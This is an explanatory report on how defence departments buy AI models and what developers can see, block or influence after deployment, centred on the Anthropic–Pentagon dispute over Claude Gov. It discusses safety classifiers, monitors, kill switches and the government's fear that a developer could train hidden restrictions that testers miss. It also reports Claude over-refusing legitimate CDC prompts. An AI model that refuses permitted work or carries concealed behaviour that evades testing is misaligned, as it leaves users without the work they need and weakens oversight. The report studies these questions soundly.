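# Arm's-length defence procurement of AI models: what developers can see of military use, and what they can bargain for

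## How defence departments buy AI models

In arm's-length procurement of AI, a defence department buys a finished AI model as a commercial product, and the company that trained the model has little or no part in how the military applies it. Most of these products are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They can summarise reports, write software, search through intelligence and carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. Their developers trained them for general purposes, and armed forces now use them for many tasks, from staff paperwork to proposing targets.

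When a defence ministry needs a new weapon, it usually writes a specification, and a contractor spends years building to it. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the example of the F-35 fighter, which was conceived in the mid-1990s and whose first aircraft arrived in 2011. The contractor knows what it is making, but a company that sells a general-purpose model may not know what the military does with it, because the same model serves a bank's lawyers and an air force's planners. The company can find out only if somebody tells it or it has some means of looking.

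Goussac and Boulanin call the two ends of this range developmental procurement, in which the military leads or shares in the design, and off-the-shelf acquisition. They divide a typical purchase into six phases: assessing the operational need, specifying technical requirements, exploring suppliers and inviting tenders, evaluating and negotiating, managing the contract and delivery, and reviewing the result. A developmental contractor helps to shape the requirements. The seller of a ready-made model typically turns up at the tender, product in hand, when the military has already worked out what it wants the thing for. (For AI the phases often overlap and repeat, so the line is blurrier in practice than on paper.)

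The US military buys some AI at arm's length, through licences and large commercial platforms, and some through government programme offices that manage integration, testing and upgrades. According to Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, generative AI increasingly arrives the first way, while programme offices handle AI that has to run on a space system or at a forward position with poor connections.

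In this report, the *developer* is the company that trains the model. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are the developers with the best-documented military business. An *integrator* is a contractor that builds another company's model into a system it supplies to the military, as the data-analysis company Palantir does. A *usage policy* is the developer's written list of what customers may and may not do with its model. A *classified network* is a government computer network for secret information, closed to people without clearance and usually cut off from the internet. The *Department of War* is the name the US Department of Defense has used for itself since September 2025, and "the Pentagon" means the same body.

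### The routes of purchase

A model can reach a military user by at least four routes. Tillipman (2026), a procurement lawyer, argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that a developer's rights depend largely on the route, meaning who holds the contract, which legal form it takes and how the model gets to the user.

A defence department can sign an agreement directly with a model's developer. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of this kind to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling on spending. The announcement gave their purpose as "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out several steps of a task by itself (CDAO, 2025). The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, which the news site obtained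 by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. In those papers the four companies agree to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agree to exchange information with the department, so the deals were not purely arm's-length.

The legal form of a contract affects which protections the parties get by default. An *other transaction agreement* is a US contract form outside the standard federal procurement rules, and the parties negotiate most of its terms. An ordinary federal contract falls under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies default clauses and a procedure for disputes. An other transaction agreement has no such defaults, so it lacks any protection or remedy that the parties don't write in. Tillipman identifies Anthropic's July 2025 award as a two-year prototype agreement of this type. Maginative's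 *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet*, a trade-press report, extends the description to all four awards and adds that OpenAI had won a pilot earlier that summer. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) instead described the awards as places on a new contract vehicle under which the four firms compete for task orders. The two accounts may be compatible, since an agreement with a high ceiling still needs individual orders to fill it.

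When OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks at the end of February 2026, Tillipman pointed out that the company had not identified the contract form, and that outsiders could not judge whether the published limits were enforceable without knowing it. Papers released since then partly answer the question. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the classified deal is the latest version of the prototype agreement from the previous summer. If that agreement was an other transaction, the classified deal presumably is too. OpenAI has said that the deployment is cloud-only and that the company itself runs the "safety stack", the technical safeguards around a model, such as classifiers that flag or block requests.

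A defence department can buy access to AI models through a cloud provider, which rents out computing power and offers models from several developers. The department signs a contract with the cloud provider, which has its own agreement with the developer. This is convenient because the big cloud companies already have government contracts and operate data centres fit for secret information.

It is hard to tell how much military use runs this way. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their technology on classified systems. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026), by Senator Elizabeth Warren, lists them as SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The list includes both model developers and firms best known for hosting other people's software. Warren complained that the department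 had released virtually no contractual details. Without them, an outsider can't tell which hosts will carry which models, or whether a developer's usage policy comes with its model.

When a defence department uses a model inside an integrator's platform, the department has a contract with the integrator, and the integrator has a separate one with the developer. The soldier or analyst works under the first contract. The fullest public account of such a case is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* of March 2026, issued in Anthropic's lawsuit against the US defence department. The court recorded that US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir. From March 2025 the department also used Claude Gov, a set of models dedicated to national-security users,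 through Anthropic's partner platforms.

Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, a military data platform. Tillipman, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that Claude was generating proposed targets in Maven during the 2026 campaign in Iran. CDAO's July 2025 announcement also mentions models inside Advana, the department's analytics platform, and a language-model workspace that the company Ask Sage powers for the Army and that staff at the combatant commands can use.

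A developer's terms can still bind the government when it gets a model through a third party. Parameter's *Military AI Race Heats Up*, a news summary from February 2026, reported that Claude was then the only leading model in classified settings, that it got there through third parties, and that the government still had to follow Anthropic's usage policy. But in such cases the developer's terms are part of someone else's contract. Tillipman warns that the rights and restrictions may end up spread over several layers of contracts, with the developer's own agreement with the government no longer deciding how the military uses the model. After July 2025, for example, Anthropic had a direct $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, but its model was separately in use on classified networks under Palantir's agreement.

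**Open-weight model, no contract.** A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights. A military can then download them, move them onto a classified network and use them there indefinitely without signing a contract. The developer may attach a licence with restrictions, but cannot learn from the download who is running the model or for what purpose. This route also leaves no procurement record, which makes it the hardest of the four to document.

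The table shows the usual arrangement for each route. The records column is the least certain because the relevant clauses are mostly secret. For example, The Intercept found that the government had blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 2026 amendment.

| Route | Who signs with whom | Who runs the model | Who holds the records of use | Whose terms bind the military user |
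|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct agreement | Department with developer | Developer, usually on cloud servers | Department and developer, in whatever shares they agree | The negotiated agreement |
| Cloud provider | Department with cloud provider; cloud provider with developer | Cloud provider | Department and cloud provider | The cloud provider's contract, plus any developer terms it passes on |
| Integrator's platform | Department with integrator; integrator with developer, often with a cloud provider as well | Integrator, often on a cloud provider's servers | Department and integrator | The integrator's contract, plus any developer terms it passes on |
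| Open-weight download | Nobody | The military or its contractor | The military or its contractor | The published licence, if there is one |

### One request, from the analyst to the model

In the longest chain, an analyst reaches the model through an integrator's platform and a cloud host. A hypothetical example shows what each party could know.

An analyst at a military headquarters has a few hundred reports of vehicles near a river crossing. She asks the software which vehicles appeared there more than once this week. She knows why she is asking, but she would word the question the same way whether her commander wanted to strike a convoy or keep his own troops out of the way of refugees using the same bridge.

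The integrator's platform combines her question with the sighting reports and standing instructions on how to format the answer, then sends it all on. At this stage, the platform still has her account, her unit and the workspace she has open. It may also record whether the answer goes into a target file or a briefing on road traffic. A cleared engineer at the integrator could probably work out the purpose of her question from these records.

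When the bundle reaches the cloud host, the host needs to know only which customer's account sent the request, how large it is, and what rate to charge. The host's servers hold the contents, but a cloud company ordinarily has no reason to read them.

The model receives the full text of the request, including the question, the sightings and the instructions, and returns an answer. But the model is a file running on someone else's machine, so the developer's staff learn nothing about the request unless some copy or signal travels back to the company. Classified networks exist largely to stop information from leaving.

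So information about a request's purpose goes no further than the integrator's platform. The text of the request reaches the model, but by default the developer sees neither. A contract can give the developer some form of monitoring, but a developer who read the whole exchange in the bridge example would still not know whether it concerned an attack.

### Why departments buy ready-made

Officials' most common argument is speed. Military procurement developed around ships and aircraft, on the assumption that needs stay stable while a project moves through its stages. Goussac and Boulanin cite testimony to the British Parliament in which representatives of Palantir and the weapons company Anduril put the life of an AI product at weeks or months. A model built to a government specification on the old timetable would be out of date on delivery. In wartime, an advantage from AI can also vanish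 within months as the enemy adapts, and Ukraine's experience is the usual evidence.

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth argued in a January 2026 AI strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also ordered that within 180 days every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, regardless of the developer's own policy. This fits the department's view of commercial buying, in which a customer who has paid for a product decides what to do with it, within the law. In an accompanying speech quoted by LexBlog, Hegseth ruled out any AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

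Commercial buying can be slower than its advocates suggest. Parameter reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had agreed to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, which serves about 3 million employees. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) dates the official announcement that ChatGPT had joined the portal to 31 August, some six months later. The product that arrives can also be more limited than the commercial version. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one anonymous official said that 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home did the work of four hours on government systems, where users could not build agents or connect the model to an inbox.

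Price is the argument with the least published evidence. It is plausible, because a developer spreads the cost of training over all its customers, so the military pays only a share of something that would be very expensive to build alone. CDAO also hoped to get better terms by using the buying power of the whole federal government through the General Services Administration. The sums are modest by defence standards. Even if spent in full, the four ceilings of July 2025 would total $800 million over two years, about 6 per cent of the $13.4 billion at which Lugo and Davis put the department's autonomy and AI portfolio for fiscal year 2026 alone.

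Access to the best models is probably the most important reason, because private companies own them and which one is best keeps changing. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the troops would have been stuck with that model if it had fallen behind. A department that buys finished products from several vendors can switch to a better one. Michael, who had an interest in presenting the change of vendors favourably, said that about 90 per cent of classified work had by then moved from Anthropic to other vendors, and that users of Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster.

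OpenAI said it signed its classified contract because the military needs strong models to counter adversaries who are adopting AI. It said it had held off earlier because it did not think its safeguards were ready.

Critics think the urgency is partly manufactured, and that the people who profit from it have too much influence over procurement. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* objects that industry leaders now help to shape the acquisition, testing and oversight of technology in which they have a financial stake, with minimal transparency towards the public. Goussac and Boulanin are less hostile to speed, but they note that procurement is also the stage at which a state puts its legal obligations and its promises about responsible AI into practice, through requirements and tests. Some of those requirements and tests belong to the slow parts of the process, and a department that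 buys a finished model in a hurry may skip them. Testing is the hardest part to replace. Trials of a machine-learning system give only a partial picture of how it might fail, whereas an aircraft behaves predictably under given conditions.

Neither side in this argument says much about what the seller can see. The department considers how it uses a purchased product its own business, and the critics mostly want the public or independent testers to be able to see that use.

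### Britain and Ukraine

The United Kingdom is also moving towards commercial buying. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a fast lane for software, AI and off-the-shelf products that opened in April 2026. The fast lane takes three months, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award.

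The Ministry of Defence sets out its rules for AI in a directive called JSP 936. The directive establishes a five-level risk rating, requires staff to monitor a system's performance after delivery, and directs that contracts consider access to "data and algorithms as well as the resulting models". But British defence contracts draw on standard conditions known as DEFCONs, which were written for patents, designs and technical documents and do not cover model weights or training data. A contract on standard terms can therefore leave open who may inspect the weights, move them to another supplier's servers or keep running them if the vendor withdraws the service. CSIS proposes new clauses, including a neutral third party to hold copies of the weights and a minimum notice period before a vendor can withdraw or materially change its service.

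The six recommendations concern what the buyer can see of the supplier, and none is meant to tell a developer what the ministry does with its model. CSIS also wants larger vendors to disclose which underlying models their systems contain, which suggests that a ministry buying from an integrator may not know whose model it has bought, just as the developer may not know how the ministry uses it. Britain's defence ministry faces this risk because its ten largest suppliers take 39 per cent of its procurement budget and AI can be a subcontracted part of their platforms.

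Ukraine is the other country with well-documented purchases of military AI, though these are of drones and similar equipment rather than language models. Early in the war, according to Goussac and Boulanin, it bought commercial off-the-shelf systems and repurposed them, and took donations from partners. It has since shifted towards domestic production, still mostly with foreign components. Since April 2023, a state initiative called Brave1 has brought soldiers, manufacturers and investors together. The early phase was an extreme form of arm's-length procurement, since a company that makes camera drones for the general public has no say in what a buyer later attaches to them. In the later phase, procurement has moved towards makers who work closely with the units that use their products.

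### Chronology, 2024 to November 2026

Much of the public evidence on defence procurement of AI models exists because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026) traces the dispute to autumn 2025, when the department wanted Claude on GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to replace its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic treated both uses as *red lines*, meaning uses that a developer says it will not permit under any contract. The department responded with a *supply-chain-risk designation*, a formal finding that allows the government to exclude a supplier from certain systems on security grounds.

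It made two such designations under different laws, so two courts have reached opposite results. In the *Anthropic v. DoW Summary Judgment Order* (2026), Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found unlawful retaliation against the company. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation a month later, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper report based on Reuters and Al Jazeera. Most recently, Michael gave CNBC an interview, which Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays.

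| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI drops its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses; Google reverses a similar ban the following year | The Intercept |
| November 2024 | US intelligence and defence agencies begin to use Claude through Palantir | Preliminary injunction ruling |
| March 2025 | The Pentagon begins to use Claude Gov through partner platforms | Preliminary injunction ruling |
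| 14 July 2025 | The Pentagon announces agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each | CDAO |
| Autumn 2025 | Talks on Claude for GenAI.mil expose the dispute over "all lawful uses" | SiliconANGLE |
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth issues his AI strategy memo, with the "any lawful use" requirement | Goussac and Boulanin; Tillipman |
| 27 February 2026 | Hegseth announces that Anthropic is a supply-chain risk; President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using its technology; OpenAI signs for classified networks | Tillipman; The Intercept |
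| 2 March 2026 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announces added wording on domestic surveillance | Tillipman |
| March 2026 | The Pentagon formally designates Anthropic; Anthropic sues; on 26 March the California court grants a preliminary injunction | Freedom Bunker; U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| 1 May 2026 | The Pentagon announces classified-network agreements with eight companies, Anthropic not among them | Warren |
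| 27 August 2026 | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic on one designation | *Anthropic v. DoW Summary Judgment Order* |
| 31 August 2026 | Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini on GenAI.mil | Vincent |
| 10 September 2026 | Michael says about 90 per cent of classified work has left Anthropic's models | Vincent |
| 25 September 2026 | The appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation, 2–1 | Adevărul |
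| 13 October 2026 | Anthropic asks the appeals court to rehear the case | Adevărul |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange | Adevărul |
| 20 November 2026 | Michael says on CNBC that Anthropic remains a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon does not use Claude for "war activities" | Freedom Bunker |

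## What a developer can see once its model is deployed

When a business uses an AI model through an ordinary commercial internet service, its requests run on servers that the developer operates or rents. Each prompt arrives with an account name. A classifier, usually a smaller model that recognises certain kinds of content, scores the prompt for, say, the chance that someone wants help breaking into a computer. If the score is high enough, software can withhold the answer or flag the account, and an employee can review the account's other prompts. The developer can then warn the customer, limit the account or close it. Closing it works at once because every new request has to pass through the same servers.

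In August 2026, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human intentions more reliably, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. Anthropic can learn what a customer is doing only from the safeguards, because training happens before the customer uses the model and the policy sets rules but doesn't monitor use.

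If a cloud provider hosts the same model for a government customer, the prompts go to the provider's servers instead of the developer's. The developer's classifier can still run there, but the developer may not receive its scores, depending on the contracts. The developer probably can't close an individual user's account, because it may not know who the users are. It could ask the provider to act, or stop supplying the provider.

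On a classified network, the developer's ordinary offices can't get a live feed even if everybody agrees that they should. A score that the classifier produces stays inside the network until someone with the authority to release it carries it out, and a command to block a request can't get in from outside. (OpenAI says it runs its own safeguards in its classified deployment, but that depends on a closer working relationship.)

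A customer that runs the model on its own hardware holds the weights and decides what other software runs with them, so it can leave out the classifier. After the contract ends, the model keeps working until the customer deletes the weights, unless the developer has built in a technical lock. A military that downloads an open-weight model has this control from the start.

The table's rows on commercial service and Claude Gov follow the court's findings. The other two rows are inferences from who operates the machines, and a contract could change some of the answers.

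| Where the model runs | Can the developer see prompts? | Can it block a request or stop the model? | Can it shape the next version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own commercial service | Yes, within any privacy terms | Yes | Yes |
| Government cloud, run by a provider | Only if a contract sends records back | Only through the provider | Yes, if the provider and customer adopt it |
| Classified network, as with Claude Gov | No | No | Yes, if the department approves it |
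| Customer's own hardware | No | No | Yes, if the customer installs it |

### Claude Gov

Claude Gov has a monitor that records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. The monitor cannot block or change the model's answers, whatever the score. The court's findings do not establish who reads the scores, or whether anyone does, though presumably the department or its contractor could.

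Anthropic cannot view the prompts themselves. Its part in deployment ends when it hands the model to the department or to the prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract. The court found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model after that.

The deployed model's weights also stay as they were on the day it arrived, and it does not learn from the people who use it. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, whereas a maker of conventional software can send out a patch that changes a few lines.

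The department and outside cloud providers test the security of each new model and evaluate it independently before the department approves it for operational use. The testers write prompts that mimic real tasks and compare the answers with baselines and with what people produce. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the department's feedback and requests.

That leaves the usage policy, which the court called "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see whether the department complies. By January 2026 the version for the department's platform partners allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

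This combination would make monitoring difficult even for a developer who could read the scores. An analyst who asks Claude to find patterns in thousands of phone records might be investigating a foreign spy network, which the policy allows, or Americans, which it may not. A classifier built to flag hacking would constantly flag the work of a unit whose job is to hack foreign computers, even though Anthropic permits that work. So a developer would need scores designed for military users, and probably some information about the purpose of each request.

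### Where the findings come from

Almost everything the court found about Claude Gov's technology comes from Anthropic. The company submitted declarations (written testimony) from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. Ramasamy's declaration is the source for the unreadable scores, the invisible prompts, the static model, the lack of any means to shut it down, and the testing by the department and cloud providers.

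The government offered no evidence against these points in the San Francisco case. Judge Lin decided the case by summary judgment, a ruling without a trial in which a court can accept evidence that the other side has not rebutted. She called Anthropic's lack of access undisputed because the department did not contest it, which is weaker support than an independent inspection of the systems would provide. She used Ramasamy's account partly as technical background, because the government's file was, in her words, "entirely silent" on the subject.

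Anthropic also had a motive for stressing how little it could do, since the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to sabotage military software. But the Pentagon and its contractors operate the systems, and could have contradicted the company fairly easily if it was wrong. Instead, the Pentagon moved closer to Anthropic's position, and its concession is better evidence than the company's word alone. In a memo of 2 March 2026, Emil Michael claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. On 17 March he told the court that such interference was "reasonably likely". His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern", and they relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in their own argument.

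The parallel case in Washington is less clear-cut. Michael listed, in a further declaration, ways that Anthropic could affect its models both before and after delivery, one of which apparently involved Anthropic engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court there in April, that such engineers could reach a deployed model only if the department let them in, and would work under its oversight. The company also said that it had "no back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff could not log into a department system to modify or disable a running model.

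These two positions may conflict less than they appear to. An engineer whom the department has invited inside might well be able to see and change things, while the company's staff at their own desks cannot. The "no kill switch" evidence is strong for staff at their desks but has little bearing on the invited engineer.

It also covers only one developer's models, on department systems, under the arrangements in force before the dispute. There is no comparable public evidence about what Google or xAI can see on classified networks, and their contracts may work differently.

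### Sight, control and influence

People on both sides of this dispute have used words like "control" and "veto" for several different abilities. *Sight* of use means knowing what people ask the model and what it answers. *Control* over a deployed model means being able to stop it or change what it does while it runs. *Influence* over the next version means deciding how to train the model that may replace it.

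Anthropic has all of these abilities on its own commercial service, but with Claude Gov it has only influence, not sight or control. It wrote in its brief that it can influence how its models operate for the department "only prior to operational deployment". It also denied being able to push "undisclosed or unsanctioned changes" to a deployed model, which does not rule out a new version that the department knows about and has approved.

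By the summer, the Pentagon's case rested mainly on the argument that Anthropic could train its own moral and policy judgments into an updated model, and that testers might not notice because large language models are opaque. Judge Lin answered that the department tests every new model and decides when to deploy it, and that it had offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate. The appeals court in Washington took the worry more seriously. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that the department reasonably feared it might alter the design. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the judges held that training restrictions into the model counts as manipulating it under the statute in that case, whatever the company's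 motive.

Both rulings are consistent with the same account of the technology, in which the developer cannot change the deployed model but does shape the next one.

The Pentagon has a point on the underlying technical question. Testers can try only a limited number of prompts, so a model that misbehaves only in rare situations could pass. But this is true of every vendor's models, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The worry is also about trusting the people who train the model, and it gives no reason to think they can watch or interrupt an operation.

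Influence can shape military use considerably, and Anthropic had already used it in the department's favour. The standard commercial version of Claude may refuse to work with classified material, so Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle it. The company could also train the model to refuse certain requests, and it would then do so even on an isolated network with nobody from Anthropic watching. But the model could base a refusal only on what was in the prompt, so training would not help in a case like the river crossing, where the wording does not reveal the purpose.

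The influence a developer has through new versions is also slow and imprecise. It cannot use a new version to stop one operation, because the change affects everyone who installs it. The department can keep using the old version for as long as its contract allows, or longer if nobody can make it stop.

The dispute over a supposed Anthropic "veto" shows how easily people confuse a contractual right with technical control. Michael said in one of his declarations that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. His March memo called this "an approval role in the operational decision chain". If his account is accurate, the department would have been obliged to call Anthropic. But if an officer had gone ahead without calling, Anthropic would not have known and could not have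 stopped him. Anthropic says it offered contract language disclaiming any operational veto.

### Why the developer cannot see

There are several separate reasons for a developer's blindness, and a better contract would help with some of them more than others.

Secrecy rules are the most obvious limit on what a developer can see. To see classified information, a person needs both a security clearance and a "need to know", which means that whoever holds the information accepts that the person needs it for their work. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and some of its staff had personal clearances, yet the company still had no direct view of how the department used Claude. A contract could create a need to know by giving named employees a task, such as investigating the model's mistakes, but it could not declassify what they found. An engineer who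 learned why Claude had misread a secret document might be unable to explain it to the colleagues who train the next model, unless they had clearances too or the department approved a version with the secrets removed.

Network isolation would remain a problem even if everybody had a clearance. AIChief, a news site summarising Ramasamy's declaration, reports that Claude runs in an "air-gapped" system, with no connection to outside networks, and that a third-party contractor manages it. This account is second-hand, so the exact degree of isolation is less certain than Anthropic's lack of access. A contract can't produce a live feed across an air gap, but it could require someone inside to review a set of records every month and send out whatever is safe to release. The department already has a procedure for bringing new models in, so material does cross the boundary, although secret networks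 have tighter controls on what leaves than on what enters.

The integrator stands between the developer and the department largely because of contracts, so contracts could also require it to tell the developer more. As in the river-crossing example, the integrator may be able to work out the purpose of a request when the developer cannot. The developer could ask it to report errors, or the general kinds of task the model performs. The integrator could agree only if its own contract with the department let it pass the information on, and without such a clause its promise to the developer might be worthless. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an unnamed official claims that an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive about one use of Claude. Anthropic flatly denies this. In the official's account, Anthropic asked its business partner for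 information that it had no direct way of getting.

Commercial confidentiality would limit what a developer can see even if no military secrets were involved. A law firm does not want its software supplier reading its clients' files. A defence integrator has the added concern that the developer might one day sell a competing product, and the integrator's own product includes the instructions it gives the model and the way it selects documents. It is hard to say how much this matters in defence because the contracts are mostly secret. In principle, the two companies can remove this obstacle by agreeing what the developer may see and what it may do with the information, as long as the government does not object.

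Sharing Claude Gov's risk scores with Anthropic would be a sensible first step. The monitor already produces them, so nobody would have to invent a way of measuring use on a classified network. A score also reveals much less than the prompt behind it. The department might still worry that a sudden jump in activity would reveal an operation, but it could release monthly totals after a delay. Anthropic could then see how often the monitor rated a prompt as risky, but not whether anyone had crossed a red line, because the totals would include neither the prompts nor the reasons for them.

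### What the developer loses as an engineer

Apart from any question of policy, a developer that cannot see its model in use has trouble improving it. When a commercial customer complains about a bad answer, and the privacy terms allow it, an engineer can look at the exchange, reproduce the mistake and add similar cases to the tests for the next model. The engineer can do none of this if the complaint never reaches the company.

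A 2025 incident shows how a developer can hear about a problem and help fix it. The commercial version of Claude was refusing some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. Once Anthropic heard about this, it worked with its partners and the government so that the agency could use the model for its work. But a refusal is easy to spot, and the agency had good reason to complain. If Claude had left one important sentence out of a long summary, the reader might never have noticed. On a classified network, even a reader who did notice might have no way of telling Anthropic.

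Ramasamy stated that, outside the argument over usage restrictions, Anthropic "only ever received positive feedback" from government customers about Claude's performance. In court this was evidence of a good relationship, but it is less reassuring to an engineer, because all large language models make mistakes, as Anthropic acknowledges. US agencies had been using Claude since 2024, so it is unlikely that nothing had gone wrong. Users probably either didn't notice the mistakes or didn't report them to Anthropic.

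The developer also does not know the conditions in which its model works. The integrator chooses which documents the model receives, what tools it can use, and whether a person checks every answer or the model carries out a series of steps by itself. The court accepted that the risk of error rises when a model acts with little supervision. So the same version of Claude could be reasonably safe on one platform and dangerous on another, and Anthropic might not know which kind of platform it was on.

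Even a model that never changes can become less reliable, because the material it has to read can change. Michael's March memo warned of "drift", in which Claude would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and the court accepted Anthropic's reply that a deployed model stays the same. But an enemy may start using new code words or disguise its vehicles differently, and the unchanged model would then give worse answers. A developer that could see the failures might realise that a new version was needed.

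All this leaves the developer with little basis for estimating how reliable the model is. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, and the developer knows neither figure. Testing can only partly make up for this. By a standard statistical rule, if a model passes *n* independent test cases without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. So 3,000 perfect results would put the rate below roughly one in 1,000. If a military then sent the model 50,000 requests a day, that would still allow up to about 50 failures daily. The rule also holds only if the test cases are a fair sample of the real requests, which a developer cannot draw without having seen those requests.

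The department is better placed to test a model for military use because it knows what it wants the model for, and this matters to the argument over autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael by email that the company's proposed limits came from its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Based on its own training and testing, Anthropic thought that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. The department could fairly reply that it had tested Claude on military tasks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic knew how it had trained the model and how it behaved for many commercial customers. The best estimate of Claude's reliability would use both kinds of knowledge, but as far as the court's findings show, Anthropic learned how Claude performed in military use only when the department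 chose to send feedback.

Anthropic's inability to see how the military uses Claude weakens its warning less than it would weaken a guarantee. The company could say, without watching any military operation, that its own tests had not shown Claude to be reliable enough to kill without human supervision. To guarantee that Claude was reliable enough, the company would have needed evidence from the conditions in which the military meant to use it.

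## How developers have learned of military uses

Anthropic could not read what the Department of War typed into Claude Gov, so it could learn about a particular operation only if somebody told it. Four publicly known cases from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of who tells the company, how late it finds out and what it can still do in response. A party has confirmed some of the facts in these cases, a court has found a few, and much of the rest comes from press reports, often with unnamed sources.

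### The Maduro operation

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president, on 3 January 2026. Six weeks later, Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cited two unnamed sources who said the military had used Claude during the operation, not only to prepare for it. Axios could not establish what Claude did. Albergotti's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (2026) reports that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid, through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. Albergotti thinks Claude had no meaningful part in the capture. He has talked to people at Palantir about how it uses language models, and writes that these models usually make up 10 to 20 per cent of a custom application, often to make the software easier to use.

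Anthropic would not say whether anyone had used Claude in this or any other operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary, has since, in discussing the raid, treated Claude's use as fact.

The department says Anthropic asked Palantir about the raid afterwards. Albergotti, citing a senior defence official, reports that the subject came up soon after the raid, at a regular check-in between the two companies. A senior Palantir executive gathered that Anthropic disapproved, and told the Pentagon. A senior administration official gave Axios a similar account, and took the question to imply that Anthropic disapproved because people had been shot. Michael gave the same outline on the record in a March podcast interview, which *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) summarises. He said he had worried that the software might fail or refuse in "the next fight like this one", and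 had told Hegseth.

Anthropic told Albergotti that this account of the exchange was false. It said it had not discussed the use of Claude for specific operations with the department, nor with partners such as Palantir "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Hegseth raised the matter in person on 24 February. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Amodei denied the company had voiced any concerns or had discussed the subject outside standard operating conversations.

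Given the exception for technical discussions, both sides could be describing the same conversation. An executive listening for a moral objection might have heard one in a question about how the model had performed. This is a guess, and the evidence in court did not settle it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had only a declaration in which Michael described a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. The department's file did not show whether the comment was about Claude's abilities, the ethics or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use.

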